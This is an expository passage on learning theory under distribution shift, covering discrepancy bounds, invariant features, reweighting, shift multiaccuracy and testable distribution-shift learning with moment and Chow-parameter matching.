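A different saving comes from line 2 of the proof, which compares only h with f*. The learner doesn't know f*, but it does know h, so it has no reason to take the maximum over both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fixed h and defined the *localized discrepancy* (their name for it is disparity discrepancy) as the largest value of

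dis_test(h, f) − dis_train(h, f)

over f in the class. There is no absolute value, because only an increase in disagreement can make the bound worse. The localized discrepancy is never larger than the global one when h belongs to the class, and the same three lines prove the bound with it.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, went further and considered only classifiers whose training error is at most some level r, a restriction they call "localized". Suppose the labels switch at 0.5, and the class contains all thresholds and their reversals. The training inputs are uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The global discrepancy is 0.9, and the discrepancy localized at the correct threshold is 0.45. The discrepancy restricted to classifiers with a training error of at most 0.01 is zero, intuitively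 because training data concentrated around the switch locates it very precisely. Swapping the training and test input distributions leaves the global and localized values unchanged but raises the restricted one to 0.18, because a small mistake about the switch now affects many more test inputs.

The refined bound requires f* to be among the classifiers that remain. Choosing r larger than λ ensures this, but the learner doesn't know λ. In the earlier example where thresholds can't express the fixed labelling rule, λ is 1/3, and the classifier that achieves it, the threshold at 1, has a training error of 1/3. Setting r = 0.1 excludes that classifier and leaves only thresholds close to 0.5. These all agree on the test inputs, which lie above 0.75, so the restricted discrepancy is zero. The threshold at 0.5 also has no training error. Everything the learner can measure is now zero, but the threshold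 at 0.5 is wrong on every test input, and the smallest joint error among the remaining classifiers has risen to 1.

### Features that look the same in training and testing

Neural networks let a learner reduce the discrepancy by changing the inputs. In *domain-adversarial training*, one part of a network converts each input into a list of numbers, its features, and a second part predicts the training labels from them. A separate network learns to distinguish training features from test features, and the first part learns to produce features that the separate network cannot distinguish. If the first part succeeds, the features are *invariant*, meaning that their distribution is the same in training and testing. The method therefore reduces the training error and the discrepancy together. But replacing inputs with features also changes λ, which becomes the smallest joint error of any classifier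 that uses only the features.

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this ruins the result. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with the label +1 above −1/2. The test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with the label +1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs +1 between −1/2 and 3/2 has no error on either distribution, so λ = 0 for the class of intervals. If the features are x + 1 for training inputs and x − 1 for test inputs, both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, and every measure of distance between them is zero. But the training label is now +1 above 1/2, while the test label is +1 below 1/2. Because the two labels are opposite at each feature value, any classifier's training and test errors add up to 1, so λ = 1 and a classifier with no training error is wrong on every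 test input.

The bound holds both before and after the change of features. For intervals on the original inputs, the discrepancy is 1 and λ is 0, while after the change the discrepancy is 0 and λ is 1. The bound for a classifier with no training error is therefore 1 in both cases, but the part the learner can measure falls from 1 to 0.

If the learner instead maps each test input x to 2 − x, the test features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the label is now +1 above 1/2, as in training. The classifier then makes no mistakes. Both choices of features have the same training error and the same discrepancy, so the learner cannot tell from its measurements which one works.

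Zhao and colleagues also proved a more general limit, which applies when the labels +1 and −1 occur with different frequencies in training and testing. For any classifier h that acts on features,

err_train(h) + err_test(h) ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²,

provided that D_labels is at least D_features. Here D is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, a measure of the difference between two distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. D_labels compares the label frequencies in training and testing, and D_features compares the two distributions of features. The reason is simple when the features are invariant. The classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so it answers +1 equally often on both distributions. If the true frequencies differ, it must be wrong somewhere.

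For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease in the training data and 50% in the test data. With invariant features, the theorem gives a joint error of at least 0.07, but a direct count gives a much larger bound. The classifier diagnoses the same fraction q of patients in both populations, so its errors are at least |q − 0.1| and |q − 0.5|, which add up to at least 0.4. Thus a hospital with a much higher rate of disease is a poor candidate for feature matching, no matter how closely the features match. Equal label frequencies don't guarantee a small joint error, however. In the example with the intervals, half of the labels are +1 in both the training and test data, so the theorem's lower bound is zero, although the joint error is 1.

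The researchers then tested for the effect on photographs and scans of handwritten and printed digits. They trained a domain-adversarial network on pairs of datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four experiments, test accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined while training accuracy kept improving. A learner without test labels could not have detected the peak. The theory predicts this decline, and a similar one appeared on datasets that the researchers had deliberately unbalanced. But they didn't measure λ during training, so the accuracy curves alone don't prove that a growing λ caused the decline.

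Zhao and colleagues also proposed replacing λ in the upper bound with the probability that the training and test labelling rules disagree, taken on whichever distribution makes it smaller. The new bound requires the labelling rules to belong to the class, a condition that the theorem's statement omits. The new term is zero under covariate shift, so the theorem as stated would imply that similar marginals and a low training error guarantee a low test error. In the earlier grid example, covariate shift holds, the discrepancy is almost zero and always answering −1 has no training error, yet that answer may be wrong on every test input. The discrepancy doesn't reflect the alternating rule because no threshold follows it. Even when the labelling rules belong to the class, measuring the new term generally requires test labels.

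### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting can reduce the discrepancy without changing any inputs. Mansour and colleagues proposed weighting the training examples to minimize the discrepancy between the weighted training sample and the test sample. This is easy for thresholds and their reversals on a line, where each training example gets a weight equal to the fraction of test inputs between it and the next training example to its right. This assumes that no test input lies to the left of all training examples. For other classes, the weights are the solution of a linear program, which may be very large. Reweighting can't fill gaps in the training data. If a fifth of the test inputs lie in an interval with no training examples, the discrepancy stays at 0.2 or more.

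Stavropoulos points out that λ in the resulting bound is defined on the reweighted training distribution, and that reweighting can increase it by any amount. This happens in the earlier task where reweighting raises the test error from 0 to 1. Before reweighting, the best threshold has a training error of 0.1 and the discrepancy is 0.9, so the measurable part of the bound is 1, and λ is 0.1. Afterwards, the learner's new threshold has no weighted training error and the discrepancy is zero, so the measurable part is 0, but λ is 1 because every weighted training label is the opposite of the test label.

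Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, later developed an algorithm that doesn't use one fixed set of weights, and it outperformed discrepancy minimisation in their experiments. Redko and colleagues still describe the bounds from this line of work as containing a term that nobody can estimate. Reweighting and feature matching remain reasonable if there are independent grounds to expect λ to stay small. Low values of the measurable terms don't provide those grounds, because the learner may have lowered them by raising λ.

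### Shift multiaccuracy

If the learner leaves the training distribution and the inputs alone, λ stays fixed, and the remaining task is to make the rest of the bound as small as possible. A learner that simply minimises training error gets a bound of

opt + localized discrepancy + λ.

Earlier impossibility proofs show that λ is unavoidable but leave open whether opt is also unavoidable. The extra term matters even without shift, because λ then equals 2·opt and the bound becomes 3·opt. Mansour and colleagues had criticised this triple counting.

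In November 2026, Stavropoulos showed that the learner can remove opt by aiming at a different target. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a hypothesis h is

SMAE(h) = max over f in the class of [ dis_test(h, f) − err_train(f) ].

The formula's value is small if, for each classifier f, h disagrees with f on test inputs at most slightly more often than f disagrees with the training labels. So h must stay close to classifiers that fit the training data well, but it may differ a lot from those that fit badly. The formula uses training labels and test inputs but no test labels. It also allows *randomized* hypotheses, which may answer +1 with some probability on a given input.

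Replacing the test inputs in the formula with training inputs gives the *multiaccuracy error*, MAE(h), known from research on algorithmic fairness. If the class is closed under complement and MAE(h) is zero, then h disagrees with every f in the class exactly as often as the training labels do, although h may still get many individual examples wrong.

Two inequalities connect these quantities to the test error:

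- err_test(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.
- SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + localized discrepancy.

The proof of the inequality for test error starts with line 1 of the classical proof, err_test(h) ≤ err_test(f*) + dis_test(h, f*). By the definition of SMAE, dis_test(h, f*) is at most err_train(f*) + SMAE(h). The two errors of f* again add up to λ. The new proof avoids opt because it never uses the training error of h.

For the other inequality, given any f in the class, the disagreement dis_test(h, f) is at most dis_train(h, f) plus the localized discrepancy, and dis_train(h, f) is at most err_train(f) + MAE(h). Subtracting err_train(f) gives the result.

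Together, the inequalities give

err_test(h) ≤ MAE(h) + localized discrepancy + λ.

The new bound has the same form as the classical one, with MAE(h) in place of err_train(h). By the triangle inequality, MAE(h) is never larger than err_train(h), so for a given h the new bound is at least as tight. Its main advantage is that the learner can bring MAE(h) close to zero with enough training data, whereas no classifier in the class has a training error below opt. An existing algorithm achieves this small MAE by repeatedly calling an ordinary learner for the class.

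Stavropoulos also proved that nothing is lost in the step from SMAE to test error. For every h,

SMAE(h) = max over all labellings of the test inputs of [ err_test(h) − λ ].

The inequality for test error shows that the right-hand side can't exceed SMAE(h). To prove the reverse inequality, suppose some f in the class labels the test inputs. Then err_test(h) equals dis_test(h, f), and λ is at most err_train(f), because f makes no test errors. So err_test(h) − λ is at least dis_test(h, f) − err_train(f), and choosing the f that maximises this expression gives SMAE(h). SMAE(h) is therefore the smallest c for which a learner can guarantee that h has test error at most λ + c, whatever the test labels are. The learner can estimate SMAE(h) from its data, even though it can estimate neither the test error nor λ.

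### An example with two constant classifiers

The class of two constant classifiers illustrates what the new target changes. Suppose that 60% of training labels are +1. Always answering +1 gives a training error of 0.4 and always answering −1 gives 0.6, so opt is 0.4. The two classifiers disagree on every input, so the discrepancy is zero for any pair of marginals.

Suppose h answers +1 with probability q, regardless of the input. It disagrees with the constant +1 with probability 1 − q and with the constant −1 with probability q. Its shift multiaccuracy error (SMAE) is therefore the larger of (1 − q) − 0.4 and q − 0.6, which is |q − 0.6|. The SMAE is 0.4 when h always answers +1 (q = 1) and zero when q = 0.6.

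| Share of +1 among test labels | λ | Test error when always answering +1 | Test error when answering +1 with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The hypothesis that always answers +1 has an error of λ + 0.4 if every test label is −1. The randomized hypothesis's error never exceeds λ, and it equals λ exactly when the test labels are all the same.

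In the middle row, where nothing has shifted, the randomized hypothesis does worse than always answering +1. Its error is 0.48 instead of 0.40, because it sometimes gives the less common answer regardless of the input. The gap is wider if all test labels are +1, when its error is 0.4 instead of 0. Always answering +1 is therefore the better choice for someone who expects the test labels to resemble the training labels. The randomized hypothesis is for someone who wants protection against every possible labelling, but that protection is relative to λ, which is 0.8 in the middle row, so the guarantee there is weak.

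## Accept or reject: what testable distribution-shift learning promises

When the discrepancy between the two marginals is large, bounds of the classical form are too weak to be useful, but the learner must still output a classifier. A TDS learner may reject in that case, so its promised error contains no discrepancy term. Stavropoulos, in *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, describes the goal as certifying that the test distribution differs from the training distribution, that the classifier's test error is low, or both.

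### The definition

Klivans and colleagues fix a concept class and a distribution D over inputs, such as the standard Gaussian. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution, unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, and two small numbers ε and δ. It then either rejects the whole test set, or accepts and outputs a hypothesis h. It must satisfy two conditions:

- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then err_test(h) ≤ ψ(λ) + ε.
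- **Completeness.** If the test marginal equals the training marginal, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

The function ψ differs between results; for example, ψ(λ) may be 2λ. In the realizable setting, λ is zero and the promised error is at most ε. The probabilities are over the random draw of the samples.

The guarantees assume only that the training inputs follow D. The training labels, test inputs and test labels may all be arbitrary. If the training inputs don't follow D, there is no guarantee for either acceptance or rejection. Klivans and colleagues note that for homogeneous halfspaces, testing the training inputs could replace this assumption, but they leave the formal statement to later work.

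Soundness limits the probability that the learner accepts and outputs a classifier whose error exceeds the promised bound, but not the share of accepted classifiers that exceed it. Suppose δ is 0.05 and, on some shifted population, a learner rejects 95% of the time and outputs a useless classifier the other 5%. It satisfies soundness, although every classifier it outputs for that population is useless.

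A small δ is therefore valuable, but it is harder to get than in ordinary learning, where one can run the learner several times and keep the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on fresh labeled examples. This comparison is impossible without test labels, so Klivans and colleagues take a majority vote instead. If each run has error at most η, except with probability at most 0.1, then a vote of enough runs has error at most 4η, with a failure probability as small as desired. The test examples that a successful run gets wrong more than a third of the time make up at most 3η of the test distribution, since otherwise the average error would exceed η. On any other example, a run is right with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so a vote of many runs is almost always right, and the rare exceptions add at most another η. Voting therefore raises an error bound of λ + ε to 4λ + 4ε.

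### Four kinds of change

The marginal and the labelling rule can each stay the same or change. The table uses the best known guarantee, λ + ε, and omits the failure probability δ.

| Marginal | Labelling rule | What the learner does | Test error if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Must accept | At most λ + ε, where λ = 2·opt |
| Same | Changed | Must accept | At most λ + ε, where λ may be as large as 1 |
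| Changed | Same | May accept or reject | At most λ + ε, where λ = 0 if the rule belongs to the class |
| Changed | Changed | May accept or reject | At most λ + ε, where λ may be as large as 1 |

If only the rule changes, the learner has to accept because its data look the same as if nothing had changed. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, as in the earlier hospital example, the accepted classifier may be wrong on a tenth of the new patients, but λ is also 0.1. If every label is flipped, it may be wrong on all of them, but λ is then 1. The guarantee holds in both cases because the definition counts the harm from a changed rule as part of λ. Anyone who relies on an acceptance therefore needs a separate reason to believe that λ is small.

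The guarantee is most useful when only the marginal changes and the rule belongs to the class. Acceptance then means the error is at most ε, however unusual the test inputs are. If the rule is outside the class, λ can be large even though the rule stays the same, as in the earlier example, where thresholds could not express the rule and λ was 1/3.

If both the inputs and the rule change, the learner may reject because of the change in inputs, which also protects the user from the changed rule. This protection is accidental, and a rejection gives no information about whether the rule has changed.

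### What a rejection proves

If the marginals are equal, the learner rejects with probability at most δ. A rejection is therefore strong evidence that the marginals differ, but it is not evidence that the classifier would fail. In the earlier example where all test inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, the shift reduces the classifier's error to zero. A learner that compares average inputs would still reject, because the average is 0.5 in training and about 0.9 in testing.

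Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that learns to estimate collision risk for self-driving cars in a big city and is then used in the suburbs. The inputs clearly differ, so the learner might well reject, even if the model would estimate the risk there accurately. The definition allows a learner to reject whenever the training and test distributions differ at all, although later versions require it to accept some harmless shifts.

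Acceptance doesn't prove that the marginals are equal either, and proving that would usually be impractical. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, state that telling the uniform distribution on the d-dimensional hypercube from any distribution at total variation distance ε or more takes on the order of 2^(d/2)/ε² samples. With 100 yes-or-no features, 2^(d/2) alone is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. For the Gaussian, no finite number of samples is enough. A practical learner therefore checks only for differences that could invalidate its guarantee about the classifier.

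### Why fresh data cannot validate the classifier

In the realizable setting without shift, one can check a classifier by drawing fresh labelled examples, counting its mistakes and rejecting it if there are too many. This check works even if the learner relied on a false assumption about the inputs.

Under distribution shift, the fresh labelled examples come from the training distribution, so the count estimates only the training error. In the earlier example of the far off-centre halfspace, a classifier that always outputs −1 would pass the check but could be wrong on every test input, even though a single halfspace labels both distributions perfectly.

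Even without any shift, fresh data can fail to settle the matter in the agnostic setting. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced *testable agnostic learning* for this case. Many efficient agnostic learners are known to work only when the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian. Testable agnostic learning pairs such a learner with a tester that must satisfy two conditions. For any distribution, it should be unlikely that both the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds opt + ε. If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester should be likely to accept.

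Counting mistakes can't replace the tester, because the tester should sometimes accept and sometimes reject at the same error rate. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the classifier gets 25% of fresh examples wrong. If the class contains an almost perfect classifier that the learner missed because the inputs weren't Gaussian, the tester should reject. If the inputs are Gaussian and every classifier in the class has an error of at least 24%, the tester should accept.

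In testable agnostic learning, the learner can measure its own error but doesn't know opt, the benchmark for that error, whereas in TDS learning it can measure neither its test error nor λ. The realizable setting is therefore trivial in testable agnostic learning, because the learner can check its error on fresh labeled data, but not in TDS learning.

Neither problem is harder in every case. A parity function labels a point by whether the number of −1s among certain coordinates is even or odd. Klivans and colleagues show, for example, that realizable TDS learning of parity functions takes only polynomial time under any distribution on the hypercube. Agnostic learning of the same class, with or without a tester, probably takes nearly exponential time, even when the inputs are uniform.

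*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) counts both models among "self-certifying" algorithms, which check whether their own assumptions hold. This description fits TDS learning only partly, because the learner checks the test inputs but assumes the distribution of the training inputs without checking it, and it cannot check whether λ is small.

### How the guarantee has tightened

The learner picks the classifier with the smallest training error and calculates the discrepancy between the two input samples. It accepts only if the discrepancy and the sampling error are both of order ε. The first guarantee then follows from the classical bound, which limits the test error to about opt + λ + ε. Since opt is never larger than λ, Klivans and colleagues state this as 2λ + ε, or λ + ε if some classifier in the class has no training error. However, all known ways of calculating the discrepancy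 take exponential time, even for halfspaces.

Their general method from 2023 avoids that calculation and is efficient for many classes, including decision trees and intersections of a few halfspaces. But it guarantees only that the error is at most 32λ + ε. Since no error can exceed 1, this bound is trivially true once λ reaches 1/32, or about 3%.

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) lowered the error guarantee to λ + opt + O(ε), where O(ε) means at most a constant times ε. Its learner tests the localized discrepancy of the classifier it has found, instead of the global discrepancy. For the classes it covers, this matches the guarantee already available from exhaustive search, with much less computation.

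In November 2026, Stavropoulos removed opt as well by combining the 2024 test with training for a small multiaccuracy error. If the resulting hypothesis is randomized, standard techniques can turn it into an ordinary classifier, as long as no single input has a large probability.

The differences are large even in the earlier example of a faulty instrument at two identical sites, where opt is 0.1 and λ is 0.2.

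| Method | Promised test error, apart from ε | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2λ | 0.4 |
| Klivans and colleagues, 2023 | 32λ | 6.4 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024 | λ + opt | 0.3 |
| Stavropoulos, 2026 | λ | 0.2 |

The two-worlds proofs rule out any guarantee that multiplies λ by a constant below 1, so the 2026 guarantee has the best possible constant. A better guarantee would have to depend on something other than λ. The example shows that improvement is possible, since an ordinary agnostic learner would achieve an error close to 0.1 on these two sites.

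### Recovering ordinary agnostic learning

When there is no shift, λ is 2·opt, so the 2024 guarantee of λ + opt becomes 3·opt. Ordinary agnostic learning requires opt + ε. With the weaker guarantee, nobody could prove that TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning, though one would expect it to be, because it also has to handle shift.

The gap matters because 3·opt can be much easier to reach. Stavropoulos cites a result that, for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs and any constant μ > 0, an algorithm achieves (1 + μ)·opt + ε in polynomial time. Reaching opt + ε takes far longer, at least for *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages. Proofs that agnostic learning is hard therefore did not imply that TDS learning is hard under the old definition.

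The 2026 definition keeps completeness but changes soundness. If the learner accepts, the shift multiaccuracy error of h must be at most ε. By the earlier formula for that error, this is equivalent to guaranteeing a test error of at most λ + ε for every labelling of the test inputs at once. The old definition allowed the learner to fail on a different set of samples for each labelling, whereas the new one requires a single set, with total probability at most δ, to contain the failures for all labellings.

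If the marginals are equal, the learner must accept, and its hypothesis has a multiaccuracy error of at most ε. That bound alone guarantees only that the hypothesis's error is at most 2·opt + ε. A three-bit version of an example from *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Each input bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the third bit. The class contains all classifiers whose output depends only on how many bits are +1. The best of them outputs the majority of the three bits. It is wrong when the first two bits agree with each other but not with the third, so opt is 1/4.

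The hypothesis that outputs the first bit disagrees with every classifier in the class exactly as often as the label does, because swapping the first and third bits doesn't change the number of +1s. Its multiaccuracy error is therefore zero, but it is wrong half the time, which is exactly 2·opt. No processing of its outputs can reduce this error, because the first bit is independent of the label.

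Casacuberta and colleagues solve the problem by calling the multiaccurate learner repeatedly. They group the inputs by the average of the hypotheses found so far, and the next hypothesis must be multiaccurate within each group. Suppose the first two calls in the example return the first and second bits. One group then contains the inputs where both bits are +1. In that group, the number of +1s determines the third bit, so a multiaccurate hypothesis must output the third bit. The same is true in the other groups. The average of the three hypotheses is positive exactly when most of the bits are +1, so its sign is the majority vote, whose error is opt.

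In general, the final average is multiaccurate and *calibrated*, which means that its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. Earlier work showed that these two properties together are enough for agnostic learning. The procedure needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁵ calls, each with a multiaccuracy error of order ε².

The calls change the labels but not the distribution of the inputs, so the assumption about the training marginal still holds. A TDS learner can therefore answer each call. It receives training and test inputs from the same distribution, so it must accept, and its hypothesis is multiaccurate. From this, Stavropoulos concludes that for any class closed under complement, an efficient TDS learner yields an efficient agnostic learner with error at most opt + O(√ε).

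Because the conversion involves a square root, the TDS learner needs an ε on the order of 0.0001 to come within 0.01 of opt. The conversion also extends hardness results for agnostic learning to TDS learning, but in a weaker form.

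## Algorithms that certify low test error

Efficient TDS learners run a quick check on the unlabelled test inputs instead of computing the discrepancy, which takes exponential time. Each check comes with a proof that the test error can't be large if the inputs pass. One check counts the test inputs whose labels the training data doesn't determine. Two others, moment matching and Chow matching, compare averages over the test inputs with the same averages over the training distribution.

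### Counting test points in the disagreement region

Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and one threshold labels both the training and the test data correctly. In the training sample, the largest input labeled −1 is 0.49 and the smallest labeled +1 is 0.51. About 100 examples typically leave a gap this wide. Every threshold that fits the training data lies in this gap, including the true one. These thresholds all agree on any input outside the gap, so the learner knows the labels there with certainty. The interval (0.49, 0.51) is the *disagreement region*, the set of inputs on which at least two of the classifiers that fit the training data differ.

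The learner picks one of these thresholds, say 0.5, and counts the test inputs in the gap. If the test inputs are uniform on [0.8, 1], none fall in the gap, so the learner accepts, and its test error is zero. If they are uniform on [0.48, 0.52], half fall in the gap, so the learner rejects. This is cautious, because even if the true switch is at 0.49 or 0.51, the threshold at 0.5 is wrong on only a quarter of these inputs, and it may be wrong on none.

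Klivans and colleagues turned the idea into a method for any class in the realizable setting:

1. Find a classifier h that fits the training data.
2. Consider all classifiers in the class that disagree with h on at most a small fraction ε′ of inputs from the training marginal.
3. Reject if more than a fraction ε/2 of the test inputs lie where two of these classifiers differ. Otherwise output h.

With enough training data, the true classifier is among those in step 2, so h can be wrong only inside the region. This is true for any test distribution, which gives soundness. Completeness is harder, because the region must also be small under the training marginal, or the learner would reject data that has not shifted. For thresholds with uniform inputs, the region extends ε′ to either side of the switch and has probability 2ε′. The largest ratio of the region's probability to ε′, here 2, is the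 *disagreement coefficient*. It comes from active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. A larger coefficient requires a smaller ε′, and the number of training examples grows roughly as 1/ε′.

For homogeneous halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, the coefficient grows like the square root of the dimension. Turning the vector w by a small angle ε′ can change w · x by about ε′ times the length of x, and a Gaussian input in d dimensions has length close to √d. The region is therefore a band around the boundary with a half-width of about ε′√d and a probability of about 0.8ε′√d. This growth is manageable, and the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues needs a training sample on the order of (d/ε)^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Checking whether a test input x lies in the region is also easy because it requires only the largest and smallest values of w · x among the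 vectors w near the learned one.

The guarantee of low test error depends on the assumption that λ = 0. In the earlier example where thresholds can't express the fixed labelling rule, all the test inputs lie far from the gap, so the learner accepts and mislabels them all. It cannot detect from its data that λ is 1/3.

### Noisy labels and the angle between halfspaces

When labels contain errors, the learner can no longer be certain of any label. For homogeneous halfspaces, the learner can use geometry instead. Klivans and colleagues assume that the training inputs are isotropic log-concave, meaning that they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction and that the logarithm of their density is concave. The standard Gaussian is an example. Under such a distribution, the probability that two homogeneous halfspaces disagree is within constant factors of the angle between their vectors.

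Let w* be the vector of the halfspace that achieves the joint error λ. The argument runs as follows:

1. An existing polynomial-time learner finds a halfspace, with vector w, whose training error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε.
2. Both halfspaces have a training error of order λ + ε, so they disagree on at most O(λ + ε) of the training inputs. The angle between w and w* is therefore also O(λ + ε).
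3. A tester examines the test inputs. If it accepts, every halfspace within an angle θ of w disagrees with the learned one on at most a fraction Cθ of them, for some constant C.
4. The learned halfspace then disagrees with w* on O(λ + ε) of the test inputs. Since w* has a test error of at most λ, the learned halfspace has a test error of O(λ) + ε.

Step 3 is a weaker condition than requiring the whole disagreement region to be small. With d = 100 and an angle of 0.01 radians, about 8% of Gaussian inputs lie where *some* halfspace within that angle differs from the learned one, but none of these halfspaces differs from it on more than about 0.3% of inputs. In the realizable setting, the learner can reduce the angle with more data until the whole region is small. Noise prevents this, because λ limits how precisely the training data determines w*. The tester therefore has to bound each halfspace's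 disagreement with the learned one separately, although there are infinitely many halfspaces.

It can do so because disagreement requires special inputs. If a second halfspace leans away from w by an angle θ in a perpendicular direction u, the two differ on x only when

|w · x| ≤ tan θ · |u · x|.

So x must lie close to the learned boundary or very far out along u. The tester, which comes from research on testable agnostic learning, uses low-order moments to bound how many test inputs fall in either region, for all directions u at once. It needs on the order of d⁴/(θ²δ) test inputs. With d = 13 measurements and θ = δ = 0.1, that is about 29 million times a constant.

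### Matching moments

Most classes have no such simple geometry. Moment matching is a more general method, which uses only averages of monomials. A *monomial* is a product of input coordinates, such as x₁x₂ or x₃², and its degree is the number of factors. Its average over a distribution is a *moment*. For a chosen degree k, the learner of Klivans and colleagues works in three steps:

1. It computes the average of every monomial of degree at most 2k over the test inputs, and rejects if any average differs from the corresponding moment of the training marginal by more than a small tolerance Δ.
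2. It fits a polynomial p of degree at most k to the training labels by least squares.
3. It accepts and outputs the sign of p(x) as the label of x.

The reason for comparing moments is a *transfer lemma*. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are polynomials of degree at most k with coefficients no larger than B in absolute value. If the test inputs pass step 1, then

|E_test[(p₁ − p₂)²] − E_train[(p₁ − p₂)²]| ≤ B² · d^(4k) · Δ,

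where E denotes an average over the inputs. The proof is short. The square of a difference of polynomials is itself a polynomial, of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of the moments that the learner has compared. With one input variable and p₁ − p₂ = a + bx, for example, the average of the square is a² + 2ab·E[x] + b²·E[x²]. Two distributions with the same mean and the same average of x² must give the same value. The learner sets Δ small enough to make the right-hand side negligible.

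The lemma compares polynomials, but the classifier f that achieves λ is not usually a polynomial. A polynomial that is close to f on average over the training inputs isn't enough, because it may be far from f exactly where the test inputs lie. *Sandwiching polynomials* avoid this problem. They are two polynomials with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

and they are close to each other on average over the training marginal. The inequalities hold at every point, so they hold under any test distribution.

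For a decision tree, one can build such a pair by cutting off the long paths. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the hypercube, and a tree with 1,000 leaves checks one yes-or-no feature at each branching. After cutting every path that continues past k features, let p_down follow the shortened tree and answer −1 at each cut, and let p_up do the same but answer +1 at each cut. The indicator of each path is a product of at most k factors of the form (1 ± x_i)/2, so both functions are polynomials of degree at most k. They differ only at the cuts, where the difference is 2. There are at most 1,000 cuts, and a random input reaches each with probability 2^(−k), so the average difference is at most 2 × 1,000 × 2^(−k), which is below 0.01 for k = 18. The constructions for other classes are much more complicated, and many come from research on pseudorandomness.

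To see how the sandwich bounds the test error, write ‖g‖ for the square root of the average of g². Since f lies between the two polynomials,

‖f − p‖_test ≤ ‖p_up − p_down‖_test + ‖p_down − p‖_test.

Only polynomials remain on the right, so by the transfer lemma the learner can replace both test averages with training averages. The first training average is small because the sandwich is tight. The second is small if λ is small, because p fits the training labels well and the labels mostly agree with f. Wherever the sign of p differs from f, p and f differ by at least 1, so the fraction of test inputs where this happens is at most the square of ‖f − p‖_test.

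The same calculation explains the large constant in the guarantee of 32λ + ε. A wrong label differs from f by 2, so a training error of λ_train contributes 2√λ_train to a root-mean-square distance. The proof counts this contribution twice, once in the distance from f to the labels and once in the distance from the labels to p, for a total of 4√λ_train. Squaring gives 16λ_train, and separating out the ε terms doubles this to 32λ_train.

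### Why squared distance matters

"Close on average" has two common meanings. *L1 sandwiching* requires the average of p_up − p_down to be at most ε, while *L2 sandwiching* requires this of the average of (p_up − p_down)². L2 sandwiching can be much stricter. If the two polynomials differ by 100 on one input in 10,000 and nowhere else, the average difference is 0.01 but the average squared difference is 1.

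Moment matching requires the L2 version because no transfer lemma holds for absolute differences. Suppose a training input is 0 with probability 3/4 and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability, while a test input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both distributions have mean 0, variance 1, and an average x³ of 0. The average squared difference between the polynomials x and 0 is 1 under both distributions, but the average absolute difference is 0.5 in training and 1 in testing. An absolute value isn't a polynomial, so low-degree moments don't determine its average.

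Since p_up − p_down is never negative, its average absolute value is just its average, which moments determine. The other term, p_down − p, is the obstacle because it can be positive for some inputs and negative for others.

Moment matching also rejects the harmless shift from inputs on [0, 1] to [0.8, 1], because the average input changes. The method based on the disagreement region accepts the same test inputs.

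### Matching Chow parameters

*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* removed the need for L2 sandwiching by testing the inputs together with the trained hypothesis. The *Chow parameters* of a hypothesis h are the averages of h(x) times a monomial, for all monomials of low degree. The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues has the following steps:

1. Train a hypothesis h by any method.
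2. Over the test inputs, compute the average of every monomial of degree at most ℓ, and the average of the monomial times h(x).
3. Accept and output h if all of these averages are close to their values under the training marginal. Otherwise reject.

The proof starts from the fact that labels are +1 or −1, so the product h(x)f(x) is +1 where h and f agree and −1 where they disagree. Hence

Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] = (1 − E[h·f]) / 2.

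To show that h doesn't disagree with f much more often in testing than in training, it is enough to show that E[h·f] is not much lower. The learner doesn't know f, but f has a sandwich, and h is never larger than 1. This gives

E_test[h·f] ≥ E_test[h·p_up] − E_test[p_up − p_down].

Expanding the polynomials into monomials turns the first average on the right into a weighted sum of Chow parameters and the second into a weighted sum of moments. The tester has checked that all of these are close to their training values, so both averages are almost the same in training and test. In training, the average of p_up − p_down is at most ε, and replacing p_up with f changes the other average by at most ε. So from training to test, E[h·f] can fall by at most 2ε plus a small tolerance, and the disagreement can rise by at most ε plus half that tolerance.

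This works for every f in the class at once, so an accepted hypothesis has a small localized discrepancy. L1 sandwiching is enough because no step involves the absolute value or the square of an expression with unknown sign. In the previous example, the new averages let the tester detect a difference between the two distributions that the first three moments miss. For h(x) = sign(x), the product h(x)·x equals |x|, which averages 0.5 in training and 1 in testing.

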